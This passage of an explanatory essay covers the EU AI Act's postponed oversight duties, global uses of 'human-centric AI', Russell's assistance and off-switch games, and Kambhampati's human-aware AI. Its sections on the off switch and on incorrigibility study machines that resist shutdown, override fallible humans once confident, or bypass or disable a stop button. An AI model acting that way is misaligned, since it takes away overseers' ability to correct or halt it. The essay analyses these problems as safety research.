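The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, on 27 July, an amending law came into force and postponed them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Articles 14 and 26 apply from:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, credit or policing;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

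The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that this would have made compliance too expensive. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later note for businesses, reports no further change and advises companies not to count on another extension.

For many systems the wait will be longer. A high-risk system already on the market when its date arrives falls under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This test applies to the type and model, not to each copy, so a company that sells one copy of a credit-scoring program in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies in 2029. A private lender could therefore use an old program for years without the Act ever requiring it to provide a trained overseer for its applicants. Systems intended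 for public authorities, such as benefits offices, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The Omnibus also stops Article 14 from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the separate EU law on machines, and these must apply by August 2028. A modern version of Cooley's lathe, with AI controlling a safety function, would come under that law.

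The Act also originally required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they need not guarantee any particular level. The prohibitions, however, have applied since February 2025, and from 2 December 2026 they will extend to AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

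The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She argues that the EU requires too much of high-risk systems and has only given itself more time. Someone who thinks the Act requires too little could also object to the delay. The Omnibus repeats the goal of human-centric AI in its first recital but postpones the main duty that gives the phrase its content.

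### The phrase outside the EU

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. On its page *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, the OECD calls them the first intergovernmental standard on AI and links them to human rights and democratic values. One of the 2019 principles, headed "human-centred values and fairness", listed values including freedom, dignity, autonomy, privacy and equality. It also called for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination".

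The 2024 revision replaced "human-centred" in the principle's heading with the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, but kept the term in the body. It also made the safeguards more specific, replacing human determination with "human agency and oversight". The safeguards now extend to misuse and to uses "outside of intended purpose", wording quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. In both versions "human" mainly means the individual with rights, although another principle concerns benefits for people and the planet. Governments that adopt the recommendation make a political commitment that nobody can sue them for breaking.

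The G20, a forum of large economies that includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as well as many OECD members, adopted the OECD principles at its meetings in Japan in June 2019. Its leaders committed to a "human-centered approach to AI" and welcomed the principles, which they explicitly called non-binding. The principles still refer to individuals and their rights. The leaders' declaration, however, presents the approach as a way to win public trust and advance sustainable development, so "human" there means something closer to "the public".

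Japan's government had published its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* that March. The first of the seven principles is that the use of AI must not infringe the fundamental rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards. Under the principles, AI should also extend people's abilities and let them pursue different ideas of happiness, and people should not depend on it too much. The text treats people both as individuals with rights and as users whose abilities can grow, which puts it closer to Shneiderman than the EU's definition is. The principles are guidance, and Japan's 2025 AI law encourages companies to cooperate and contains no fines.

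China's usual formula is *yi ren wei ben*, officially translated as "people-centred" or "people-oriented". The government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) combines a "people-centered approach" with the well-being of humanity, the security of society and respect for humanity's rights and interests. In this wording, the rights belong to humanity as a whole. A related Communist Party slogan uses *renmin*, the people as a political body, which makes the nation's people the beneficiary and leaves the Party to interpret what they need. The initiative creates no enforceable duty, but China also has binding rules for AI. Its 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to respect individuals' privacy and other legal rights. A Chinese user can therefore have enforceable claims against a company under those rules and other laws.

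In February 2025 about sixty countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, endorsed the Paris AI Action Summit's non-binding *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. They wanted AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Human rights are listed separately, so "human-centric" presumably adds something, but the statement does not explain what. Its emphasis on sharing AI with poorer countries suggests that "human" refers to the public worldwide.

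### Does the vagueness matter?

These governments disagree about free speech, surveillance and the power of the state, yet nearly all of them accept some version of the phrase "human-centric AI", most likely because each can read its own view into it. An official in Brussels can take it to mean an applicant's right not to suffer discrimination, while one in Beijing can take it to mean social stability. Companies can accept it just as easily. Fujitsu's *Taking a Principled Approach to Development of AI (Part 2)* (2019) identified human-centric AI as the common theme of the OECD, G20 and Japanese texts and took it to mean developing AI with human ethics in mind, which hardly any company would object to.

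Something similar happened inside the expert group. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the group's 52 members, called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best in the world on the subject. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, and has described how members from industry got the term removed. The final guidelines discuss citizen scoring among their "critical concerns". Five years later the AI Act prohibited social scoring, which suggests that the vague text had only postponed the argument.

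Vague wording does not always secure agreement, either. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement, and the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance.

Defenders can answer that law has always used broad principles, because legislators cannot foresee every case. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay otherwise critical of Article 14, accepts that a law covering every field has to be open to interpretation. The EU's Court of Justice interprets a provision by its wording, context and purpose. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* similarly notes that recitals do not bind on their own but influence how courts and authorities read the articles.

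EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In a 2023 case, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores, while banks made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily, because otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection for people refused loans. The Commission takes a similar line in its draft guidance on which AI systems are high-risk. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the test in employment is the system's actual influence, so a system can still be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision. A court that wanted AI to be "a tool for people" could read Article 14 the same way, and find an override button inadequate if staff have ten seconds per case to use it.

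Even dignity, the most abstract part of the expert group's definition, can justify a legal ban. In 2004 the European Court of Justice let the city of Bonn ban a game in which players shot at each other with lasers, because the German authorities considered simulated killing an affront to human dignity. The court added that other member states did not have to share that view, so a vague principle can have legal force and still mean different things in different countries.

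The defence is convincing only where there are duties to interpret. Judges in the EU can use the phrase to choose between two readings of Article 14, but a court could do little with the G20 or Paris texts alone. Even in the EU, a recital cannot override the article it introduces, and Article 1 lists the internal market and innovation alongside fundamental rights, so a company's lawyers can also appeal to the Act's purposes. The SCHUFA judges relied on the purpose of protecting individuals from automated decisions and did not need the word "human-centric". Since the AI Act names fundamental rights in the same sentence as human-centric AI, a judge could probably reach most of the same results without the phrase.

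## Human-compatible AI: machines uncertain about what people want

The stop button that the AI Act asks for is useful only if the machine doesn't keep people from pressing it. Stuart Russell thinks the usual way of building AI gives a capable machine a reason to prevent people from switching it off. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't deliver it if someone switches the robot off on the way, so it has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct.

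### The trouble with a fixed objective

If designers state an AI system's objective wrongly, a more capable system does more damage, because it is better at achieving the wrong thing. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) quotes the warning and adds two examples. King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. A vacuum robot that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt can be working properly and still earn the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

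The designers could reward a clean floor instead, and for a vacuum cleaner that may be enough. Russell doubts that careful wording will work for machines that act across much of human life, since nobody can write down everything that people care about. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) therefore proposes three principles for designers:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
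2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" broadly, for everything a person might care about, including the distant future. Under the first principle, the machine has no aims of its own, not even survival. The second gives it a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Under the third, it treats whatever people do, including reaching for the off switch, as evidence about what they want. A route planner that followed these principles would take an instruction to find the fastest road as a clue to what the dispatcher wants, and might check before sending lorries past a school.

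### The Berkeley centre and its name

Russell had started this research before he wrote the book. When he opened the Berkeley centre in 2016, the grant from Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money. His co-investigators and collaborators came from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, and all were computer scientists except the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Russell estimated that the centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later. Open Philanthropy saw a 50 per cent chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would consider the centre's reputation reasonably good.

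Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described the centre's subject as "value alignment" and quoted Russell as hoping to make "a serious attack" on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called the essential task of our age. Neither the announcement nor the grant page explains the word "compatible". The best clue to its meaning is the subtitle of Russell's book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Two things are compatible if they can coexist without one harming the other, and Russell's main worry is whether people could live safely alongside machines more capable than themselves.

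### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the idea into mathematics. They called their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and most later authors call it an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, and consists of:

- a set of possible states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
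- a parameter θ (theta), which encodes what the person wants and stays fixed throughout the game;
- a reward, R, which depends on the state, both actions and θ;
- starting probabilities for the state and θ, which both players know, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, the person learns θ, which represents what the person wants, and the machine does not. On every turn, both players see the state of the world, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, but the machine cannot observe it directly and has to infer likely values of θ from the person's actions. If the person reaches for the kettle, the machine raises the probability of each θ that would make this sensible. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that, for the best joint play, the machine needs to track only these probabilities and the current state,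 which makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information. θ does not cover what the person believes, which human-aware AI also tries to model.

The shared reward avoids a problem with plain inverse reinforcement learning. If a robot watched people get their morning coffee and adopted the objective it inferred, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, its objective is for the person to get coffee.

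The game also gives the person a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that started with no idea of her tastes, and assumes she is acting as if alone, would conclude that she probably likes staples much better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up only 0.02, but a robot that understands she is showing it that she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

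A similar effect appeared in a simulated navigation task. When the demonstrator took the most rewarding route, the robot learned where the highest reward was and little else. A demonstration designed for teaching visited both areas of high reward, and the robot learned more about the rewards across the whole map.

Ten years later, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proved that a machine can learn only so much from people who are not trying to teach it. If the same action is best for two different goals, the machine can never become certain which goal a person has, however rational it assumes her to be. For example, someone who walks to the kitchen may want tea or coffee. The paper connects this limit with machines that resist correction. As a remedy, it proposes a single round in which the person chooses an action to be informative and the machine interprets it that way.

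### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the same approach to ask when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine moves first. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Being off is worth 0, and the machine is unsure how much the action is worth to the person.

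If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who never makes mistakes will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the average loss that the person prevents. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that, with such a person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

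The machine waits because the person's decision provides information about whether the action is good. If lightning cut the power half the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth only 1 and the machine would do better to protect itself from the lightning.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. This is more than 2, the value of going ahead without waiting, only while e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the machine's best guess, to go ahead, is wrong. With equal gains and losses, a machine inclined to act will wait only for someone less likely to be wrong than it is. The table shows what happens as the machine becomes more confident, if the person errs 5 per cent of the time.

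| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

A machine that is already certain an action is good gains nothing by waiting for a judge, even a perfect one, and loses something if the judge ever errs. Sometimes the machine is right not to wait. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

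### Deference fades as the machine learns

An assistance game rewards the machine for learning what the person wants, but the table shows that learning also weakens the machine's reason to wait. If it learns enough, it will start to override people who make occasional mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar result for people with limited rationality, finding that the machine leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

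Defenders can say that a rightly confident machine needs less supervision. They can also point out that such a machine would rarely be certain in practice, because an action's value depends on facts as well as preferences. For example, a delivery robot may know exactly what its owner wants but not know that the bridge ahead is closed.

Designers could also make the machine less confident than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the machine's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available to it. They acknowledge that in their model the person who controls the off switch is the machine's only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, look for the answer elsewhere and then decide.

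The exact result depends on how people err. The original paper assumed that the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the machine's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error. This more general analysis still requires someone to give the machine an accurate estimate of how often people are wrong.

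### Errors in the machine's own model

A machine can also be confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programmer makes a mistake. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a sign error in its code. It calculates 2 + 52θ instead and values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ.

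A shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty machine treats it as evidence about θ, and no value of θ would make it prefer to stop. In 5 per cent of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and these cases lower the average result by 2.5. The result in any other case is at most 2, so the person loses on average whatever instructions she gives.

Carey compared this with a machine that engineers have programmed to obey a shutdown instruction without evaluating it. The person can recommend the safe action and shut the machine down if it does something else, which gives an average result of 0.9. This fix is also fragile, because the faulty machine will bypass the point at which the button works if it can. Rewarding the machine for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Giving it a reward exactly equal to what it would lose by stopping works if avoiding the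 button has a small disadvantage for the machine, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as spare parts.

The off-switch theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs about θ are correct, so Carey's example doesn't contradict it. The example does show that the theorem gives least protection after something has gone wrong that the designers did not foresee, which is when people most need a switch.

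Researchers have partly answered this objection. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve assistance games that does not assume people are rational. Designers can therefore use a more realistic model of the person, but the method would not correct a sign error. Smitha Milli and other Berkeley researchers suggested that the machine obey for a while and check whether its model predicts the person's orders. Carey answers that a machine that checks for some kinds of error still cannot be corrected when it has others.

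He would prefer safety to depend on one small component that engineers can verify, rather than on every assumption in the machine's model. Both approaches seem necessary, because an independent switch protects against errors in the objective, and a machine uncertain about its objective has less reason to look for a way around the switch.

### Are preferences the right target?

The definition of an assistance game assumes a single person whose θ never changes. Both assumptions are large simplifications. Russell discusses them in his book, along with preferences for harming others and the difficulty of inferring what people want from what they do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that these problems are serious enough to require a different goal.

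If one resident of a house wants the home robot to play music at midnight and another wants to sleep, the robot has to combine two sets of preferences. A theorem published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955 suggests how. Assume that each person, and the machine, has preferences consistent enough to express as a utility function, and that the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

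U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, but not everyone accepts that argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the calculation would be impossibly large, that AI developers with competing interests would not agree to it, and that a majority's preferences can be unjust to everyone else.

Preferences that change raise a harder problem, because the machine may cause the change. A video service could satisfy its viewers by finding out what they like, or by gradually teaching them to like whatever is cheap to supply. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so measuring how well a system satisfies those preferences cannot show whether it respects people or shapes what they want.

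Researchers have extended the model to cover some of these cases. In one version, people are still discovering their own preferences, and the machine learns along with them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the person can have a different preference in each round, and the assistant sees only her actions. Both extensions let the machine keep up with changing preferences, but neither includes a rule for which changes the machine may cause. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't offer one either, and say that separating legitimate from illegitimate changes is not straightforward.

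Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is that preferences are not basic. People usually prefer things for reasons, and those reasons come from values that a single number may not capture. Someone choosing between two careers may think neither is better without thinking they are equal, but a utility function has to rank one above the other or score them equally. Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which found that even a bias towards simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones, such as that people consistently try to frustrate their own wishes.

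"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good assistant, for example, would help someone with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and would refuse to help that person hurt others. The paper suggests that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people rate highly. The raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, rather than saying what they personally want.

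Russell could fairly reply that preferences in his broad sense include such standards, since most people want assistants to behave decently. But this makes the third principle harder to apply, because a machine can observe which coffee a person buys more easily than her views on how assistants should treat strangers. The two sides disagree much less about uncertainty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that uncertainty about the objective may prevent some dangerous incentives, and their ideal assistant does not assume that it knows what a person wants. They also accept a numerical objective for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip.

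### AssistanceZero and later tests

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried a much larger one in the building game Minecraft. A person sees the blueprint of a house and builds it block by block, while an assistant that cannot see the blueprint tries to help. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block (counting air) and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each incorrect one.

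A standard learning algorithm failed to train an assistant to help a person build with blocks. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks worked slightly better, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might benefit from stopping the person from building.

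AssistanceZero separates working out the person's goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. AssistanceZero's neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and it uses both predictions to plan.

To train the assistant, the team needed a simulated person. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models with real builders. After five minutes, the real builders had finished 42 per cent of a house. Models that only tried to maximise the reward had finished about 96 per cent, and those that only imitated the recordings less than 20 per cent. The team chose a model that combined planning with imitation, which had finished 44 per cent. Working with this simulated builder, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and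 reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179.

Sixteen real people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitator. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections, such as when it built the walls too high and, after the person removed one block, removed the other extra blocks itself.

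The study is good evidence that assistance games can work on a larger scale, but weaker evidence that they are better than current training methods. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to the game. The imitator corresponded only to an early stage of RLHF and learned from few sessions of expert help. The experiment also did not test the safety argument, because the assistant had no off switch to disable. Each player had one fixed goal, a blueprint, which avoids the problems that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise.

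Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model this way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and the assistant would talk to it over several turns. Another model would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Since the judge would know the task, the assistant would gain less by fooling the user than it does under RLHF. For a programming assistant, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the code must pass, so training would reward the assistant for finding bugs the user had missed.

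*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to conversation, where the assistant must decide whether to act or ask a question first. Asking, like waiting in the off-switch game, is worthwhile because the answer may change what the assistant should do. In the tests, the assistant's model of the user is deliberately made different from the simulated user. This mismatch is a mild version of Carey's problem. It makes the tests more realistic than they would be with a perfect model, although a simulated user may still be easier to understand than a real one.

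### Friendly, beneficial and aligned

"Friendly AI" is one of three other labels that often appear alongside "human-compatible". It is the older term, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it in the early 2000s. It refers to a highly intelligent machine whose goals are good for humanity and remain good as the machine improves itself. In 2004 he suggested that such a machine should aim for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Russell's machine tries to learn the preferences that each person actually has, rather than one ideal set of wishes.

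Russell's goal is "provably beneficial AI", meaning AI that benefits people and can be proved to do so. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* quotes the centre's aim, at its first workshop in 2017, of turning the field towards systems "provably beneficial to humans". Such a proof applies to a mathematical model, and someone still has to show that the real machine and people fit that model.

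"Value alignment" names the problem, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the assistance game as a formal definition of it. Using the term does not commit anyone to Russell's solution. A program with a fixed objective that its designers happened to state perfectly would be aligned, but it would not be human-compatible in Russell's sense because it would have no uncertainty about what people want. Conversely, the designers of Carey's faulty machine followed the three principles, but a sign error left it neither aligned nor beneficial.

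## Human-aware AI: machines that model the people around them

Assistance games leave out what the person believes, but two parties with the same aim can still confuse each other if their beliefs differ. A commander who thinks a corridor is open will wonder why her robot is heading the other way. In his 2018 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Kambhampati argued that a machine needs a model of the person's mind to avoid this kind of confusion.

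### Why researchers kept away from people

Kambhampati used "AI-aware" to describe people who had to adapt to the program. Examples on Kambhampati's slides include early planning programs whose users helped by rearranging the search queue, the list of possibilities the program would examine next. Users could do this only if they understood how the program searched, while the program had no model of what they knew or wanted. A human-aware system would instead adapt to its users. Kambhampati compares it to a smart human secretary, who doesn't expect the boss to learn the filing system.

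He was puzzled that this subject had been neglected, because AI and psychology were closely connected in the early years. One reason he gave was that researchers worried about diluting the field's grand goals. Another was that they feared cheating, because a person in the loop might be doing the intelligent part. The slides mention the Mechanical Turk, the eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player inside. The fear made sense while programs were weak, because a good result from a person and a program together is poor evidence of the program's own ability.

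Kambhampati thought that better programs had made cheating less of a concern. He also argued that dealing with people is itself a demanding form of intelligence. He cited evolutionary theories that human brains may have developed more to cooperate and compete with other humans than to run away from lions. Those theories are about humans, so they don't show that a machine needs social abilities to be intelligent. But his practical argument doesn't depend on them. If ordinary people are going to work with AI every day, someone has to prevent misunderstandings, and he wanted the machine to do it.

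His slides include some evidence that this kind of awareness is useful. In an experiment with 50 pairs of people, one person played a rescue robot inside a simulated building and the other directed the search from outside. The people outside reported a heavier workload when the "robot" did not know about their difficulties. Because a human played the robot, the experiment does not show whether a program could help in the same way.

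### The four models

Kambhampati's account of a human-aware machine uses four models:

1. the machine's own model of the task, including its goals, its abilities and the state of the world;
2. the person's model, which covers that person's goals and abilities;
3. the machine's estimate of the person's model;
4. the machine's estimate of what the person believes about the machine.

A machine with only the first model plans as if it were alone. The second model is in the person's head, so the machine has to work from the third, which makes proactive help possible. For example, a hospital robot that expects a nurse to need bandages in room 4 can bring them before she asks. If it expects her to use a trolley soon, it can leave the trolley free.

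The fourth model lets the machine behave as the person expects, which Kambhampati calls "explicable" behaviour. The machine works out what the person would expect it to do and chooses a plan close to that, even if another plan would be more efficient. Suppose the nurse thinks the robot can't use the lift. A robot that models only her needs will take the lift, and she may wait for it by the stairs. If it also models what she believes about it, it can use the ramp she expects.

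To explain itself, the machine uses the first and fourth models together. It compares what is true of it with what the person believes about it, and tells the person the difference. In the hospital, it could say that it can now use the lift before taking it.

### A blocked corridor

In Kambhampati's main example, a robot searches a damaged building for injured people while a human commander directs it from elsewhere. Both start with the same map. The robot then finds that debris blocks the shortest route, which the commander still expects it to take. It can clear the debris and go that way, or it can take a detour, with or without telling the commander why.

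The example includes no figures for time, energy or the commander's attention, so those below are invented for illustration, in units that combine all three. The penalty for silence represents the trouble a puzzled commander might cause, for instance by halting the robot to check for a fault.

| What the robot does | Cost of the route | Cost of explaining or of silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
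| Clears the debris and takes the expected route | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Takes the detour and explains | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Takes the detour without explaining | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The robot should take the detour and explain it in a short message. Clearing the debris would be more predictable, but it would take 9 units more than the detour and message combined.

Now suppose the radio link is poor and an explanation adds 8. The explained detour then totals 22, so the robot does better to take the detour in silence, which totals 20. Silence is better than explaining whenever an explanation adds more than 6, the penalty for silence. Clearing the debris remains the worst choice in both cases. It becomes the best only if explanation and silence each add more than 11, the difference between the two routes. That could happen if the radio barely worked and the commander would call off the search on seeing the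 robot leave its expected route.

The robot's message in the second row is an example of model reconciliation, or explaining a decision by correcting only those parts of a person's mental model that make the decision look wrong. The robot compares its map with the one it thinks the commander has, then looks for the smallest set of corrections that would make its route the best one on her map too. One sentence about the blocked corridor may be enough. If her map also shows a second short cut that has collapsed, the robot has to mention that as well, or she will ask why it didn't go that way. It can leave out a fallen staircase at the other end of the building.

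The two models can also differ about what the robot's actions do. In an example on Kambhampati's slides, a robot tucks in its arm before moving a block. An onlooker who doesn't know that the robot can move only with its arm tucked will find this pointless, and telling her about this requirement is enough to justify the plan. But the robot must also crouch before it moves, and tucking its arm makes it crouch. If she later learns that it must crouch, but not that tucking its arm makes it do so, she will think the plan is missing a step. The shortest explanation can therefore fail once the robot explains something else. Kambhampati's group also defined a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever the robot explains later.

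Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the robot weigh explanation against effort while it is still planning. The robot chooses the plan and the explanation that minimise:

number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's cheapest plan)

The designer sets α, which determines how much the robot's extra effort counts. When α is zero, the robot keeps its explanations as short as possible, regardless of how much extra effort that requires. The chosen plan must also be the best one in the commander's corrected model, so this version does not allow the silent detour.

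In a demonstration with a real robot, clearing the debris required one correction, because the route the commander expected was impassable. The route that took the least effort ran through gaps left by collapsed walls and required three corrections. The robot should therefore clear the debris only if α times the extra effort is less than 2, the number of corrections it saves.

### Tests with people

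*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments testing these explanations, which were presented at a robotics conference in 2019. In the first, students played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's faulty map. Twelve students could mark as much as they liked, and they mostly corrected every difference. Ten others, asked to use as little information as possible, mostly gave the minimal explanations that the algorithm computes. Participants were more convinced that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some also compared the route's cost with that of the alternatives.

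In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps that might be out of date and judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and each request for an explanation deducted 5, so asking was worthwhile only when participants were unsure. The explanations listed either every difference between the maps, only those that affected the robot's route, or the smallest sufficient set.

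Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. People asked much less often when the robot took the route they expected, but still did so about a third of the time. Meeting their expectations raised the robot's plan cost. Its lowest-cost plans scored 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections, while the plans people expected scored 16 and needed none. Compromise plans scored 8.5 and needed one correction.

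The results support the idea that people can use corrections to a map to judge a plan, but they are weaker evidence about trust. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but none of its plans was unworkable, so they never had a good reason to distrust it. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) suggests that such corrections can also help people find faults in a system, which this experiment could not test. The sample was small and young, and 22 of the 27 participants were men. The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile, since 27 people with 12 maps each makes 324 cases, but the preprint reports 382 that needed explanations.

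The researchers had also supplied the participants' maps, so they knew exactly what the maps showed. Outside the laboratory, the robot has to find out what the commander believes. In search and rescue, it can start from the map that both parties had before the disaster, but in other settings it may have to learn the person's model from past interactions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book by Sreedharan, Anagha Kulkarni and Kambhampati, therefore covers explanation in a series of cases where the machine has progressively less access to that model.

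Even with a known model, the search for the best explanation can be slow. In a 2017 test, a simulated robot barman needed 19 seconds to plan when its model and the customer's differed in two ways, and more than 90 minutes when they differed in ten.

A person with the right facts may still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Human-Aware AI*, Sreedharan (2023) lists three gaps that a machine has to allow for: knowledge, reasoning ability and vocabulary. Correcting a person's map closes only the knowledge gap. The gap in reasoning ability probably helps explain why people asked for explanations even when the route was the best one on their own map, since finding the best route takes effort. The game's penalties for mistakes also encouraged caution.

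### Do language models understand their users?

The robots in these studies used explicit models that researchers could inspect. A chatbot has to infer its user's beliefs, including mistaken ones, from the conversation. The usual tests of this ability come from child psychology. In the Sally-Anne test, which Kambhampati cites, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sally will look in the basket. Many tests for language models use similar stories with multiple-choice questions. A 2025 paper by Matthew Riemer and others criticised such tests because a model that answers correctly may still not use the answer when it acts.

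*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do use it. The study first examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents. About 47 per cent of the programmers' instructions were incomplete or wrong for the task. For example, a user who sees an error about a missing package may ask the agent to reinstall it, when the package is already installed and the program is running in the wrong environment. The agents detected the problem and adapted their actions in only 19.1 per cent of the flawed cases. Otherwise they mostly followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification. Asking is sometimes the right response, so the low figure probably overstates the failure.

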